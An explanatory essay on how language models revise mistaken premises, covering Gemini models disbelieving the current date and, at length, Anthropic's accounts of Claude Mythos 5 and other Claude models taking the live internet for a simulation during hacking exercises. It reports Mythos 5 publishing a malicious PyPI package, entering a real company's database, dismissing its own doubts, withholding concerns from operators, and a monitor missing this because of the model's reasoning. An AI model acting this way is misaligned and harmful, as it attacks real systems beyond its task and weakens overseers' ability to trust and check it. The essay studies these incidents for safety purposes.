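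Deleting the replies removes useful work along with mistakes, so the small average may combine larger gains and losses. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and all the conversations had gone badly, so some would probably have improved after any change.

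Some of Lin and colleagues' results are also evidence against forgetting as the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the explicit requirements about equally often whether it saw the ambiguous request first (74.1%) or everything at once (74.3%), but it succeeded less often overall when the ambiguous request came first. If it had forgotten the clarification, it should have missed more of the requirements. Flash satisfied fewer of them when the ambiguous request came first (71.8%, down from 77.9%), so forgetting may have played some part there.

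An order effect alone is weak evidence of a failure to revise, because it can appear before the model has written anything. In *Introducing RoséBench* (June 2026), Kucharski gave models a list of 100 statements about roses and asked how many were about rosé wine. The list had 10 clear statements about flowers, then 60 ambiguous ones about flowers and 30 ambiguous ones about wine. Many models answered about 30. When Kucharski reversed the list, their estimates changed considerably, and when he shuffled it, they varied widely. The models had no earlier answer to revise, so the order of the statements must have affected how the models read them.

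*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests whether getting another turn is enough to make a model reconsider. Bronder gave Qwen3-32B small tables, each with a missing entry, and a tool for looking it up. In one case, the model had to name the only person who met three conditions. Lucas met all three, but one of Emma's entries was missing. The model named Lucas without looking up Emma's missing entry. It made claims of this kind, which the visible evidence did not support, in 33 of 512 responses.

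Bronder then replayed each of the 33 cases from the point where the model had made its claim. The model withdrew the claim all 33 times when the tool revealed an entry that undermined it, and kept the claim all 33 times when the entry supported it. A tool response in the same format but with no information never changed the answer. In these artificial tasks, the model changed its answer because of the evidence in the extra turn. The answer was also a single name, so the model had no structure to rebuild.

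People have a similar difficulty. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that flammable materials had been stored in a closet, and a later correction said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the flammable materials to explain features of the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it was weaker when the correction came with another explanation for the fire. The user's explanation that the review is a postmortem also supplies a replacement for the mistaken reading, so by analogy it should be one of the easier corrections for a model to apply. The comparison is limited because participants worked from memory, while a model usually has the withdrawn statement and its own earlier answer in its context.

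Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. This puts the scattered information in one place and leaves out the model's earlier attempts. Because models often present guesses as facts when they summarize, the user should check that the consolidated version contains only what they actually said before pasting it.

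## Models that would not accept the current year

In those experiments, the model usually at least acknowledged the missing information when a user supplied it. But when users have told models the current year, which is also missing information, several models have replied that the user must be mistaken, joking or lying.

The date is an ambiguous premise because the text a model learns from ends months before its release, while the company does further training and testing, and people go on using the model long afterward. A model has no clock, so it has to guess the date unless the prompt gives it or a tool can look it up.

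A good guess at the current date is well after a model's training text ends. Suppose the text runs to the end of December 2024, the company releases the model at the end of November 2025, and people use it for a year. On an average day of use, the text ended about 17 months earlier, so the best single guess is the end of May 2026. The public could not have used this model in 2024. The end of the training text is only the earliest possible date, but models often treat it as today's date.

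### Bing and the Avatar film

In February 2023, Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. One of them asked where *Avatar* was showing and posted the conversation on Reddit. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces much of it. The chatbot first assumed that the user meant the 2009 film. When the user named the sequel, it replied that the film would not be out until 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023.

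The chatbot then combined the two claims: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*). When the user questioned this, the chatbot changed the date to 12 February 2022, which put the release ten months away. This made its statements consistent, but it had abandoned the correct year to keep the false claim that the release was still to come. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have the wrong settings or a virus. It later told the user to admit being wrong and apologise.

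Several people got the chatbot to print what seem to be its standing instructions. According to these, its knowledge ended in 2021 and it should use web searches to stay up to date. The conversation doesn't show whether the idea that the film was unreleased came from its training or from an old web page. Willison thought the screenshots were probably real. Microsoft told Pringle that it expected mistakes during the preview.

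### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model's training data apparently ended in 2024, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He thought he might have been given an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

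*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes Karpathy's account of what happened next. He gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were also AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that AI had made them.

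Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. It confirmed headlines he had already shown it, including ones about Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

With search on, the model could choose its own queries and get results that didn't come from the user. That is a good reason to trust them more, since a user can forge a screenshot much more easily than a set of search results. But Karpathy describes only one conversation, and turning on search may also have changed the model's instructions. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving a model the same articles twice, once as files from the user and once as search results.

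### How far the doubt was reasonable

A model has good reason to doubt some of what users tell it. People invent circumstances to get models to break their rules, and Bing's leaked instructions warned about users who do this. Images are easy to fake, and Gemini 3 couldn't check Karpathy's without search. It could reasonably have replied that it couldn't confirm the date.

But doubting the user is not evidence that the year is 2024. If Karpathy's articles were worthless as evidence, the model should have estimated the year without them. Its training text had ended some time ago, so the year was probably 2025 or later.

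Suppose the model starts 90% confident that 2024 is over. If it ignores three of Karpathy's exhibits, it should still be 90% confident. To become confident that it is still 2024, it has to treat the exhibits as evidence against his claim. It can do so by deciding that they are fakes, because someone telling the truth about the date has real articles to show and little need to forge any. If each apparent fake is three times as likely to come from a trickster in 2024 as from an honest user in 2025, three of them lower the model's confidence that 2024 is over to 25%. The arithmetic is the same as for the three cues about Perth.

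The model's doubt stopped being reasonable when it claimed to see "dead giveaways" of forgery in real material. This resembles the puzzle attempts in which models reported things that weren't on the screen. The calculation also treats the three supposed fakes as independent evidence. If the model judged each one fake because it already assumed the year was 2024, it was counting the same assumption three times.

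In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user reports that an earlier Gemini model blamed a faulty clock on their machine for the 2025 dates in the output of a script they were working on. The user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025. In its written reasoning, the model considered that the user had made a typing error, really believed it was 2025, was testing the model or had a computer set to the wrong year. It didn't consider that its own information might be old.

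The model then replied that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock", which it does not have. It had apparently taken the day and month from the user and changed only the year, as Bing had. Another user in the thread warns that this can waste people's time. When that user was trying to fix a fault in a company network, the model kept blaming a wrong system date, and people may take a while to realise that the date is correct.

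### Dates treated as fiction

Gemini 3 could also reject a date given in its own system prompt. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes asking the model to edit a piece about recent events. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning, the model described the piece as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as part of the fiction. It then returned the edits she wanted without mentioning that it had taken the piece for fiction.

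Three months later, the blogger jefftk reported in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) that Gemini 3 Pro was still doing this, even when it had search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it treated news items dated 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When jefftk asked which language models were the most advanced, it described the current ones in its search results as speculative.

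In another case, the question was about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. The model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that this looked like a test. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, which the model took as further support.

A made-up 2026 could contain the same date and news as the real one, so seeing them doesn't rule out a fiction. The model has to compare how likely the two readings were to begin with. The fictional reading requires somebody to have invented a large body of consistent news, whereas the ordinary reading requires only that time has passed since training. Claude Mythos 5 also took the year 2026 as a sign that it was in a simulation, while it was in fact working on the live internet.

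Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it expects to be in one. She and jefftk both rely on the reasoning that Google shows to users. Blair describes this reasoning as lightly summarised, so the wording may not be exactly the model's.

The misreading often does little visible harm. According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, although it used a lot of time and text to work out the hypothetical. A model that reasons "if this were 2026, the answer would be Hegseth" gives the same answer as one that accepts the date.

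That works only while the model sticks to its sources. When jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered in its reasoning writing a forecast in the form of current news, which a reader could easily have mistaken for fact. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding tool to convert a website. The model offered to add links to support some statements about a war, but none of the links worked. It then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. A model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong, but inventing sources would make sense if it treated the whole task as hypothetical.

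### How training sets the year

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer then trains it to imitate example responses to prompts. People write some of these responses, and other models, called teachers, write many. Pretraining and fine-tuning both affect the year a model assumes.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and checked whether it was likelier to continue with a past form such as "was" or with "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is no longer likelier is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, it was off by an average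 of about 10 months from the end of the training data.

The second way is to have the model state the current year. Before fine-tuning, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After fine-tuning on examples that mostly weren't about the date, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those examples. Its average confidence in the year it named rose from 6% to 60%.

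### Swapping the fine-tuning responses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, looked for the source of Gemini's confusion. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team had already compared Gemini models that had been through only pretraining and fine-tuning with the finished versions. It reported that the two behaved very similarly on most safety-related measures, so the later stages of training seemed to matter less. In June 2026 the team published an informal follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which covers date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion.

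To measure date confusion, the team wrote 800 prompts asking a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model then checked whether the reasoning or the answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash often expressed this doubt after its usual fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not.

The two models differ in their pretraining, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts. To separate the effects of these differences, the team took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. One copy learned from the original responses, which other companies' models had written. A second copy learned from new responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the second kept the date confusion. Both copies had the same pretraining and prompts, so the difference must come from the responses.

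Responses from two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, produced the same pattern as Olmo's. Teachers that were more confused about the date generally produced more confused students, although every student was less confused than its teacher.

The team then looked for the particular responses that were responsible. When it mixed the Gemini and Olmo responses at random, confusion rose steadily with the share from Gemini. It also picked out the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date and treated them separately:

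| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes |
| Prompts removed | Olmo | No |

Gemini's responses to about 7% of the prompts were enough to cause the confusion, and replacing them with Olmo's prevented it. But deleting the same prompts had almost no effect, so a developer who filtered out every example that mentions a date would still get a confused model.

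So the other Gemini responses must also pass on the confusion, even though none of them mentions a date. Google DeepMind suggests two ways this could happen. Some of them may contain milder forms of the behaviour that a filter misses, or the model may infer from all the responses what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and doubting the date may fit that character. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

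The table also suggests why replacement works better than deletion. Olmo's responses give the model hundreds of examples of an assistant dealing with dates normally. Deletion leaves it with none, so it has to rely on something else. This fits a result from Van Adrichem and colleagues, who fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on data without years. The model still settled on a year, 2021, but with only 19% confidence.

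The team tried the same kind of swap on other groups of prompts, including 2,327 where the model said in a response that it might be in a simulation. None of these swaps changed date confusion more than the number of swapped responses would predict. This is weak evidence against the idea that Gemini doubts the date mainly because it has learned to suspect simulations. But Blair's explanation could still be right about the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had been through every stage of training before it wrote its responses, so the experiment shows how one model passes the confusion to another, not how the confusion first arose.

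The measure of confusion is also fairly crude. A model that remarks "I can't verify this date" and one that calls the document a forgery both count as expressing doubt, although the first remark may be sensible. The score also doesn't measure whether the doubt made the summary worse. The team describes its results as preliminary and hasn't identified which individual examples, or which features of them, transmit the behaviour.

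### What a date or a search tool fixes

Putting the date in the prompt usually changes the year a model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 years in the system prompt, and the model gave the requested year 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its verb tenses matched the requested year in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning on data with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could change the stated year or the implied year, but not both together.

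A model can therefore report the right year while still using some language that fits an earlier one. This might help explain how Gemini 3 could read the date in its prompt and treat it as fiction, but van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They worked mainly with small open models, and choosing between "was" and "will" is very different from deciding whether a news story is real.

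Whether a model has access to the date can depend on the product it is used in. According to replies in the *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* thread, Google's consumer app gave the right date because it came with search and other tools. In Google AI Studio, a site for developers, the same model had no tools switched on and kept giving the year as 2024.

Search ended Karpathy's argument and let Gemini answer most of jefftk's questions correctly, but models don't always accept the results as real. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* mentions another user, Williawa, who found that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions and sometimes doubted the search results as well. A developer could also state in the prompt that the training text ended long ago and that the model should expect unfamiliar names and events. This would supply the explanation that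 Gemini 2.5 left off its list, though none of these studies tested such a prompt.

The problem remained in June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confused about the date than the student models it taught. Other companies' models may share the problem. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's study ran a quick test of Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about the date, but not much more than Qwen did.

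## How Claude Mythos 5 took the live internet for a simulation

Gemini's doubts about the date mostly did little harm. But Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, made a similar mistake while preparing an attack with a live internet connection.

The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise. It had to break into a fictional company's practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Such exercises measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills could be, so the model ran without the safeguards that normally block attacks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact, the practice machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that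 built the exercise. Neither company noticed until a review in July. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

A longer account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. It numbers the model's actions, each a single use of a tool, up to 1,881. Around action 30, the model reached the real internet with credentials it had found in the exercise. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and it succeeded around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter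 a real company's database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

### The doubt at action 81

The model was right that the fictional company's network was a simulation, but it wrongly assumed that everything it could reach from that network was simulated too. If there is no internet access, anything that looks like the internet must be a copy. That inference is valid, like the answer about daylight in Perth, but the premise that there was no internet access was false.

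After the model reached public websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." For that to be true, somebody would have had to build copies of PyPI, email providers and payment services for one exercise, which would take an enormous amount of work. It was more likely that somebody had left a connection open by mistake, so reaching those websites should have made the model doubt what the prompt had told it.

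At action 81, Claude Mythos 5 came closest to recognizing that it was on the live internet. PyPI's registration page had bot protection, and the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it considered whether it was in a simulation and reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

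In July, Anthropic reported two reasons Claude Mythos 5 gave for taking the live internet for a simulation. It did not recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine, and the systems showed a date in 2026. Both are poor reasons, because the certificates were genuine and the real internet showed the same date.

The doubt also came about a dozen actions after the model had settled on its plan. From then on, it mostly interpreted new events as part of the simulation. At action 233, it considered whether there might be simulated text-message services. At action 396, while looking for a way to pay for a phone number, it wondered whether the simulation's payment processor had a button for faking a payment. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

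By this point, the model had gone from interpreting its environment as a closed practice network to interpreting it as a copy of the internet with its own payment firms and security companies. The prompt gave some support to the first interpretation but much less to the second. This is the same mistake as expanding "a visitor to Western Australia" into "a Scot who has moved there" without treating the more specific description as less likely.

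Anthropic also found five places where the model noticed signs of a real system but moved on because its next step would work either way. The model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, and checking whether a website loads doesn't require knowing whether the site is real. But the model never went back to test this systematically, even when its plan required it to look for cryptocurrency, which is not normally part of a practice exercise.

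### The same evidence without the history

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool result without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three cases would be only 0.2% of 1,881 actions, so these percentages seem to refer to a smaller set of about 270.)

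So the model could recognise a real system. Part of the gap was justified, because the history included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted that statement would call fewer of the results real. The copies never saw it. The 79% is harder to interpret because Anthropic didn't report how often the copies mistake a good simulation for a real system.

The prompt can excuse only so much, though. Suppose it made a simulation 999 times as likely as the real internet, and that each later clue was three times likelier on the real internet. After seven independent clues, the odds in favour of a simulation would be

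$$\frac{999}{1} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^7 \approx 0.46$$

and the real internet would be the better guess. The clues in this run were not independent, and a faithful copy of the internet would produce many of them too. But the model had more than a thousand actions in which to look for better ones.

Anthropic then paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share stayed around 60% until about action 170, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It should have risen, because signs that the internet was real were accumulating.

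Acknowledgement also changed when the software replaced the older context with a summary. After the first replacement, around action 870, it fell to almost zero and stayed there while the model published its package. After the second, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and settled near 30%. Nothing about the internet had changed either time, so the wording of the summaries probably mattered. The first summary may have caused the fall by recording the simulation as a fact, and the second may have caused the rise by leaving out the model's old arguments, but these are guesses.

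The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. Calling the note private may also invite the model to speculate more. The model was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm right after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), which is weak evidence that it was justifying what it had just done.

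When the model did admit some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. The model stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. At action 81, for example, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

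The question contained no information about the target, so it gave the model no reason to lower the probability. Even 1% may be too high for an action of this kind. If attacking a real system would do 1,000 times as much harm as giving up the exercise, a 1% chance that the target is real makes the expected harm of attacking it ten times that of giving up. The model also said it was only registering an account for now and would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. In the original run, it later needed a phone number to register and spent much of actions 300 to 560 trying to get one.

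### Clues, plain statements and reminders

If the model attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, better evidence should have changed what it did. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and resampling the next five turns. The reruns started from either action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach and had done nothing harmful, or action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. The researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to some reruns and signs of a fake one to others.

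The signs changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did. At action 67, it mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without edits, 88% of those with signs of a real system, and almost none of those with signs of a fake one. Whichever signs it saw, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of the reruns from action 58 and about 45% of those from action 67. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless".

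At the end of each rerun, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they would or might in 10% of the unedited reruns, 17% of those with signs of a real system and 3% of those with signs of a fake one. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap. The 10% is far below the 88% from the earlier test, where the peak came only a few actions later. The model may have changed its answer once it had a plan, or the two questions may have been worded differently, and Anthropic found that wording affected the answers.

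A plain statement worked much better than clues. In another set of reruns, the researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So its view of the situation did affect its behaviour, but only once the evidence was unambiguous. It would have been more sensible for the model to require near certainty that a system was simulated before attacking it than to require near certainty that it was real before stopping.

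The results also suggest that the model gave more weight to statements than to observations. The line about a live host was only text, like the prompt's sentence about internet access. Certificates and bot protection are harder to fake than a sentence, but the model could always attribute them to a good simulation, which it couldn't do with a statement that explicitly ruled out a replica.

Anthropic suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a user message near points where the model took harmful actions. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. The researchers varied how many of the model's turns came between this reminder and the action.

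| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still true and visible three turns later, but the model obeyed it less than half as often. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the model's own activity and how much from the reminder being further back in the text. Researchers could test this by filling the gap with neutral text of the same length, as Li and colleagues did with the word "Acknowledged".

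In July, Anthropic wrote that the model would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since for most of the run a rule at the start of the prompt would have been hundreds of turns back. But the reminders in the table came when the attack was already under way. An early rule might have stopped the model from forming the plan, which would be easier than getting it to abandon the plan later.

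### Readings from the model's activations

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model privately doubted it was in a simulation. The company used two tools that try to put a model's activations into words. The first, the template lens or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps", in ordinary text. The second, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), writes a paragraph describing what an activation seems to represent.

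In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens showed raised signals for words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The sentences contained no such words. The NLA gave a similar result. The model explicitly called the environment simulated for 234 actions, and 44 of these (19%) had an NLA description indicating that something was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

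Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. An NLA's output can be made up, and the T-lens gives only a score for a single word. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% has no comparison group. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the page is on the live internet or only that it works and looks like Stripe's page, which would also be true of a good copy.

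The NLA also produced descriptions that sounded like accusations. In 103 of 2,430 answers (only 4%) in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly described something like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may just have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards. The activation oracle in Jo's car-wash experiment had a similar problem.

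### What training may have contributed

Much of Mythos 5's training took place in simulations, so "this is a simulation" had usually been a correct guess. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this guess whenever they are unsure. Models make a similar mistake when they assume that the current year is the one in which their training text ended. In both cases, the model applies a premise that held in training to a situation where it doesn't.

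In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Most of these episodes involved tasks on mock websites, and in some of those tasks a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model recognised that paying with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, but did so anyway because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. The behaviour became rarer during training, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded it.

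Another decision, to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without certain tasks, seems to have made matters worse. The tasks, which Anthropic had in early versions, were impossible to complete and rewarded a model only for accepting this without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic also trained a version with these tasks, but employees found the one without them more usable. Anthropic released that one partly because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy.

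The company now regards this as a mistake. It later gave a wider range of such tasks to a copy of the model from midway through training. On 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model averaged about 4.1. The tasks teach a model to give up, not how to recognise the real internet, so if its reasoning about evidence improves anyway, the pressure to finish probably caused some of the bias.

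### Honest error or rationalisation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to a false belief. It wrote that its models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It instead identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

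One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake. The monitor, which is based on another Claude model, reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When Anthropic tested it on this run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

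The July diagnosis explains how the mistake began. Anthropic supplied the false premise, the first network was simulated, and practice exercises often include realistic details. The diagnosis also fits the reruns in which a plain statement stopped the original plan, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

But a simple false belief doesn't explain why the model didn't become less willing to attack as the evidence that the system was real grew stronger. It also doesn't explain why the model lowered its estimate of the risk when asked why it was continuing.

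Rationalisation explains them better. On this account, the model's plan influenced its conclusion about where it was. It chose the plan first, dismissed its doubts afterwards, and acknowledged real-world impact less often as it put more work into the plan. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never took such an action while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. These runs can't establish whether the model was rationalising, because the environment was in fact simulated and the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

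The same results could also have a cause less like a motive. Once a model has written many times that it is in a simulation, those sentences influence what it writes next, as the earlier reasoning did in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints. This could explain why acknowledgement fell and why the copies without the history judged the evidence differently, but it wouldn't easily explain why the model was more candid in a private note.

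An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the model a task it can complete only if a system is real, such as reporting a fault to a live service. If the model took the same mixed evidence as proof that the system was real, the goal of finishing the task would be influencing its interpretation. If it still judged the system to be simulated, habit or momentum would be the better explanation.

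The charge of recklessness has firmer support, because it would hold even if the model sincerely thought that a simulation was more likely. The model wrote that the attack would not be acceptable on the real PyPI, had reasons to doubt that PyPI was simulated, and went ahead without a proper test.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because other language models classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of their labels by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as reminders at different distances, than in any single rate. For example, it reports two different rates for the unedited transcript at action 67. In the experiment with added signs, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns. In another test from the same point, it went ahead on the very next turn about 77% of the time. The two tests evidently counted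 different things. In both, the model did not go ahead in some reruns, so the plan was not inevitable even at that point.

Anthropic was also assessing its own model. The September verdict is harsher than the July one, so a wish to protect Anthropic's reputation doesn't obviously explain the change, although a harsher verdict could help the company present its newer models as an improvement. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate.

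Some outside evidence comes from another incident with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had switched internet access on deliberately, so a hidden misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident with simulated replicas. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers also edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear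 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, so the plain statement that stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's reruns may not work everywhere.

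## Three more Claude models that misjudged what belonged to a test

Claude Mythos 5 never properly tested whether the internet it had reached was real. An unreleased research model of similar ability did test this in another exercise with the same fault, but it reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic examined that run in its September assessment, along with attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media, Irregular built the exercises in all of these incidents. The prompts again falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems it could attack.

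The research model mistook real systems for copies. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.6 mistook an outside machine for part of the exercise, though it never concluded that it was in a simulation.

### Testing whether the internet is real

The research model was attacking its assigned target when the target shut down, because the exercise kept that machine running for only 24 hours. The model searched for the missing machine and reached the public internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens on experiments and arguments about whether that internet was real.

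Some of the evidence was strong. The sites the model contacted had genuine security certificates, and it matched one certificate authority's fingerprint to the published one. Someone who copies a website's pages can't complete a secure connection with its genuine certificate without the owner's private key.

The evidence for a simulation was weaker. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was far too fast for its connection. But owners sometimes delete folders, and a nearby server can answer quickly. The model also doubted that the date was June 2026, and suggested that the exercise might be running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA".

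In its reasoning, the model interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of the real internet, 38% as a sign of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. It took no position on the rest. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to a separate copy without the history, the copy judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet. As with Mythos 5, the history gave the model some reason to be more sceptical than the copy. But counting the evidence on each side is a poor way to decide, because one genuine certificate should outweigh several fast replies.

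When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke. The model had run experiments but still misread the results.

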